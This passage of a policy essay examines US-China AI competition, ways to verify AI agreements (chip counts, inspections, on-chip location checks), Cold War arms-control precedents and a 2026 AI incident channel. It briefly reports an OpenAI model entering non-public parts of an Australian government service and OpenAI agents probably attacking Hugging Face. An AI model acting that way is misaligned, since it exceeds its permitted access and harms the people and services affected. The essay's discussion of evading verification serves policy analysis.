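He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. A percentage gap on a test doesn't measure how many months behind a country is, and Epoch AI's estimate of seven months suggests a larger lead than the two percent figure does. But seven months is still a short lead to give up a permanent safeguard for.

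His evidence on the burden is weaker, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A car maker can sell its old engine while it develops a cleaner one, but an AI developer that has to finish a test before release is delayed by the whole length of the test. Even so, many such rules would reduce the country's lead only slightly. If every new American model had to spend two extra months in testing and research continued meanwhile, a seven-month lead in released models would fall to five months and stay there. But if a rule slowed American research by 10% and Chinese laboratories kept up the old American pace, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months each year and disappear in about six years. The race argument therefore has some force against rules that slow research year after year, but very little against a fixed period of testing.

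Weaker rules also create dangers whichever country leads. Governments can require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and require developers to test whether their models help people make biological weapons. If a government drops these requirements to speed up its developers, terrorists may benefit.

### What inspectors could check

All three strategies require each side to know what the other is doing. A leader has to know how far ahead it is before it slows down, a treaty partner has to detect cheating, and a state that relies on threats has to recognise a forbidden project. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on computing power, because chips and power stations are easier to find than algorithms.

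| Method | What it could show | What it would miss | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power a country has | Smuggled and undeclared chips, and how people use them | Analysts make rough estimates now |
| Power use and satellite pictures | Where large data centres are and whether they are running | Small or disguised sites, and the kind of work | Works for the largest sites |
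| Inspections | Training records, logs and staff accounts | Sites that nobody has declared | Beginning in companies, untried between rival states |
| Mechanisms on chips | A chip's rough location, and perhaps its kind of work | Chips without the mechanism, and skilled tampering | Location checks exist; checks on the work are experimental |

A small error in a chip count can hide a large project. The world's AI computing is equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, so a 1% error is about 150,000 chips, more than xAI's Colossus had when it opened. Smuggling makes such errors likely. American prosecutors have accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 60,000 chips.

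Power use is good evidence of only the biggest computing sites. With servers and cooling, 10,000 H100 chips need about 14 megawatts, no more than a large factory. In a year they could do roughly six times the computing that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, is thought to have needed. That is far below today's frontier, but if algorithms improved at the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a hidden cluster would become about 12 times as useful in two years. Negotiators would therefore have to regularly lower any limit on computing power, unless the limit also slowed the research that produces better algorithms.

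Inspectors don't need to examine every declared chip. If a country misuses a share f of its chips and inspectors test n at random, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of a country's chips are misused, testing 300 at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If 0.1% are misused, inspectors would have to test 3,000 for the same chance. Each test also has to reveal what the chip has been doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Developers would keep a log of each training run, and inspectors could compare it with the chips' records. The method depends on software that the chip's owner can't alter, which is difficult to guarantee when the owner keeps the chip in a locked building.

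The evaluators Amodei proposes would work inside the companies, as some bank supervisors do. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a developer follows its own rules. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. As the New Indian Express points out, a data centre training its own successor looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. Satellites therefore can't tell them apart, though evaluators with access to the logs could. But neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other's nationals that much access to its best laboratories, so an agreement would need neutral inspectors or equipment that reveals very little beyond a yes or no.

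The simplest on-chip mechanism is a location check. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia has built optional software of this kind. Chinese regulators might object to hidden controls. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, which the company denied.

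Researchers also hope to identify training from the traffic between chips. Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange partial results, while chips answering customers' questions can work in small groups. A device on the network cables could measure this traffic without reading the data. However, developers now do much of their training by letting a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes, and most of that computing looks like ordinary use. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think states could eventually combine several independent methods, including devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers, but caution that some of the technology does not exist yet. Leicht and Singer similarly call the science of verification "nascent".

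### Who owns the machines, and who makes them

State ownership would simplify some of this work. A government that gathered its AI research at a few large sites could declare them all, and inspectors would deal with one owner. But state laboratories often do military work. The United States wouldn't let Chinese inspectors read El Capitan's logs, and China keeps some of its supercomputers off public lists.

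Private data centres are more numerous and serve many customers, but their owners reveal a great deal. They apply for building permits, report spending to shareholders and employ people who change jobs and sign open letters. A state project would end most of this disclosure. Private machines under a binding national rule are probably easier to check than a secret state programme, at least in the United States. Chinese companies have less freedom to refuse their government or to publish, so ownership makes less difference in China.

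Export controls help verification while most of the world's advanced chips come from a few companies in America and allied countries. Sellers have to know their customers, licences leave a record, and Washington could make location checks a condition of sale. But Ding warns that tighter controls will undermine cooperation, especially if checks on the chips themselves become a useful way to govern AI. Tighter controls may also push China towards a supply chain that future controls can't reach. Beijing has avoided Nvidia's H200s to develop its own industry, NDTV reports. A Huawei chip made in a Chinese factory needs no American licence, and Washington can't require location checks on it.

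Anthropic sees little sign that Chinese chipmakers will catch up, and cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures are a good reason to think the United States can keep its lead, but they are less reassuring for verification. If Nvidia's annual output equalled ten million H100s, 4% of that would be 400,000, enough for a very large secret project.

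Outsiders can estimate how many chips China makes because its factories still use foreign equipment. ASML knows how many machines it has sold there and roughly what they can produce. If Chinese toolmakers replace these machines with their own, other countries will lose this information, and only inspectors inside the factories could provide a reliable count.

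## What rival powers have agreed on dangerous technology

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements that worked without inspectors, while both went on building weapons. Such agreements can cover communication (how the two sides reach each other in a crisis), conduct (how and where they may use or test what they have) or capability (what they may build). Only limits on capability aim to slow a technology, although rules of conduct sometimes slow it as a side effect. On AI, the United States and China have agreed on communication and a little on conduct, but they have not limited what either may build.

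### The hotline and the test ban

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct hotline between Washington and Moscow. It carried written messages rather than calls. Its encryption machines came from a Norwegian company that sold them commercially, so neither side had to show the other its own code equipment. The line was cheap, and it addressed the danger of slow communication in a crisis, which both governments had just experienced.

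The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. The hotline did not affect the pace of weapons development and was not intended to.

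In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout had turned up in milk and in children's teeth, so the public wanted the tests to end. Negotiators had been working on a complete ban since 1958, but couldn't agree on how many inspections they needed to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests and banning only the kinds that each side could detect from outside its rival's territory.

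The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to slow warhead development, and the United States carried out about two-thirds of all its nuclear tests underground after the treaty. But the treaty helped end Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. The end of all American testing in 1992 sped up supercomputing, as simulations replaced the tests.

### Sharing a lock and a docking port

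Rivals can also make each other safer without a treaty. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, gave a public speech about the locks that the United States was fitting to some of its nuclear weapons to stop anyone from arming them without a code. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, because an unauthorised launch by either side could start a war that destroyed both. McNaughton could explain the principle without giving away the design, and a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, though it's hard to know whether the speech contributed.

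Some AI safety work, like these locks, can be shared with a rival at little risk. One example is a test of whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, as long as the tester leaves out the dangerous answers. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably are harder to share, because they also make it more useful to an army.

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit. By then the United States had won the race to the moon, and both countries could use spacecraft they already had. Their engineers mainly had to share the details of the connection. They designed a common docking mechanism and an airlock between the two cabins, since Apollo's crew breathed almost pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure and the Soyuz crew breathed something closer to ordinary air. The flight didn't slow either space programme. Later versions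 of the docking mechanism connected American shuttles to the Russian station Mir, but not until 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Ships and missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Apollo-Soyuz agreement during President Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972. Over the next two days they signed an agreement on incidents at sea and a treaty on missile defence.

The naval agreement followed years of dangerous maneuvers between American and Soviet ships. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement barred crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships in mock attacks and from shining searchlights at a ship's bridge. Each navy had to give several days' warning of dangerous exercises, and officers from both met every year to review what had gone wrong. Both navies wanted this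 because a collision could kill their own sailors and would gain them nothing. The agreement did not limit the number or quality of ships, and the Soviet navy kept growing.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited capability directly by allowing each country only two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. Both governments could see that a large defensive system would be a poor investment. If 100 interceptors stopped 100 warheads, the rival could restore its threat by adding 100 warheads, which cost less. Satellites could photograph the launch sites and the large radars that guided the interceptors. In 1983 the United States spotted a forbidden radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The radar never went into service, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

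The ABM Treaty probably slowed missile defence. The United States shut its only site after a few months of full operation, and the treaty barred both sides from testing interceptors based at sea or in space. But the technology was also disappointing, so the treaty was not the only cause. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 to build a wider defence.

A companion agreement on offensive missiles worked less well because it froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, which put 1,650 warheads on launchers that would once have held 550. A cap on AI chips would have a similar weakness, because better algorithms can do more with the same number of chips.

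### From Geneva to Washington

Talks between the United States and China on AI began after President Biden met Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation shifted to politics and trade. This account may be oversimplified. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants, though those ministries may not have sent technical experts.

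Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides gave up very little by accepting this rule of conduct, as neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The agreement left open how far a human could rely on a machine's advice.

Official talks then stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition.

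Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the work for the American side, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Malay Mail (2026). By September he was concentrating on a channel for reporting incidents, which was his focus in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi came to Washington, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

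The two governments announced the result under different names. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It also said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". China's foreign ministry told reporters that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, but Chinese statements kept using "AI". The different names do little harm unless one government later argues that a faulty system was not advanced enough to count as super intelligence.

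Both accounts describe a dialogue about risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents. American officials quickly set limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### What would count as an incident

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also expected them to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He said they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

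A week later the governments had still not said publicly which incidents they would report, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's summary of the arrangement also left out the testing and human control that Bessent had mentioned.

Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, differed on which AI incidents the United States and China would report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, suggested an alert whenever an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June 2026 an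 OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, the United States would have had to report the incident under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

The threshold matters because silence becomes informative once a channel exists. Suppose an AI agent traced to China breaks into an American power company, and officials in Washington think one such intrusion in five is a deliberate attack. They expect China to report 90% of accidents and to pass off 30% of attacks as accidents. If a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls from 20% to 8%. If none arrives, it rises to

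(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 64%.

But if China has a higher threshold for reporting accidents than Washington thinks, and reports only 40% of them, the true chance of an attack after silence is 23%. American officials would then treat a probable accident as a probable attack. Xiao warned in May that China or the United States could mistake a malfunction for an attack, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

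Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about. OpenAI says it didn't find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack had ended a week earlier. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home, and would probably need technical staff for the channel.

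### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the American rule limiting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips took effect. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. But the leaders talked through the afternoon and promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in the article, thought Beijing wanted to protect its relationship with Trump because others in his administration were behind the new restrictions.

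Tighter export controls don't automatically end talks on safety. They didn't in the Cold War either, when the United States restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union but still agreed with it on the hotline and the missile treaty. It's harder to say whether the controls made the talks less productive. In Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, Triolo argues that publicly describing China's AI progress as dependent on illicit methods will make technical dialogue harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby goes further and thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Nobody has tried that exchange, so we can't tell from the meeting in Shenzhen what it would achieve.

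In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

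Even if the promise were put in writing, it would need to define human involvement. The Pentagon used AI to pick more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day, which would have left one officer checking them in turn less than a minute and a half for each. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

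On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win, but reports no details of the guardrails or when the two sides would negotiate them.

| Date | What the leaders agreed | What it covers | How firm it is |
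|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Conduct | A statement of principle without checks |
| May 2026 | To hold a government dialogue on AI | Communication | Confirmed by Beijing, and informally by American officials |
| September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Communication | In both governments' summaries, with the details undefined |
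| 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Conduct | Bessent's account only |
| 19–20 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Unclear | Trump's announcement only |

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions AI risks but no session of the dialogue, and Trump's announcement didn't mention one either. If the promised exchange meant the leaders' own meeting, as The Korea Times had understood it, then it did happen. But Bessent had described a different kind of event, in which specialists would compare their methods for testing models.

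As of late November, Trump and Xi were due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026). Any result on AI is more likely to come from that meeting than from the G20 as a whole, which the United States has asked not to govern AI. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January, so the leaders will also have to divide their attention between AI, tariffs and minerals.

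### A ceiling or a first step

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He points out that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. Melanie Sisson of Brookings didn't expect a breakthrough in November either, but she thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

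The Cold War is weaker evidence than its dates suggest that a small first agreement leads to larger ones. The test ban came less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, but negotiators had already spent five years on it. Another nine years passed before the first treaty that limited what the two countries could build. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles and both sides had acquired satellites that could count launchers, which explains the missile treaty much better than the hotline does.

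The same history counts against McGuire's reasoning in the long run. The United States accepted limits once its rival had caught up and neither side could gain much by building more. A close race in AI could also lead to limits if both governments stopped believing that a short lead would be decisive. There is little sign of that yet, so McGuire seems right about the present. A written version of Trump's guardrails that limited even one dangerous capability would be good evidence against McGuire's view.

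The incident channel's value depends largely on how the two governments build it. If both first require their companies to report serious incidents, as Triolo suggests, each will learn far more about its own laboratories, which it would need to do to enforce any later limit. A line between two offices would achieve much less, and might go unanswered in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries already had a telephone link. The American and Soviet navies had a better arrangement, because their officers met every year to discuss past incidents and so had some practice before the next one.
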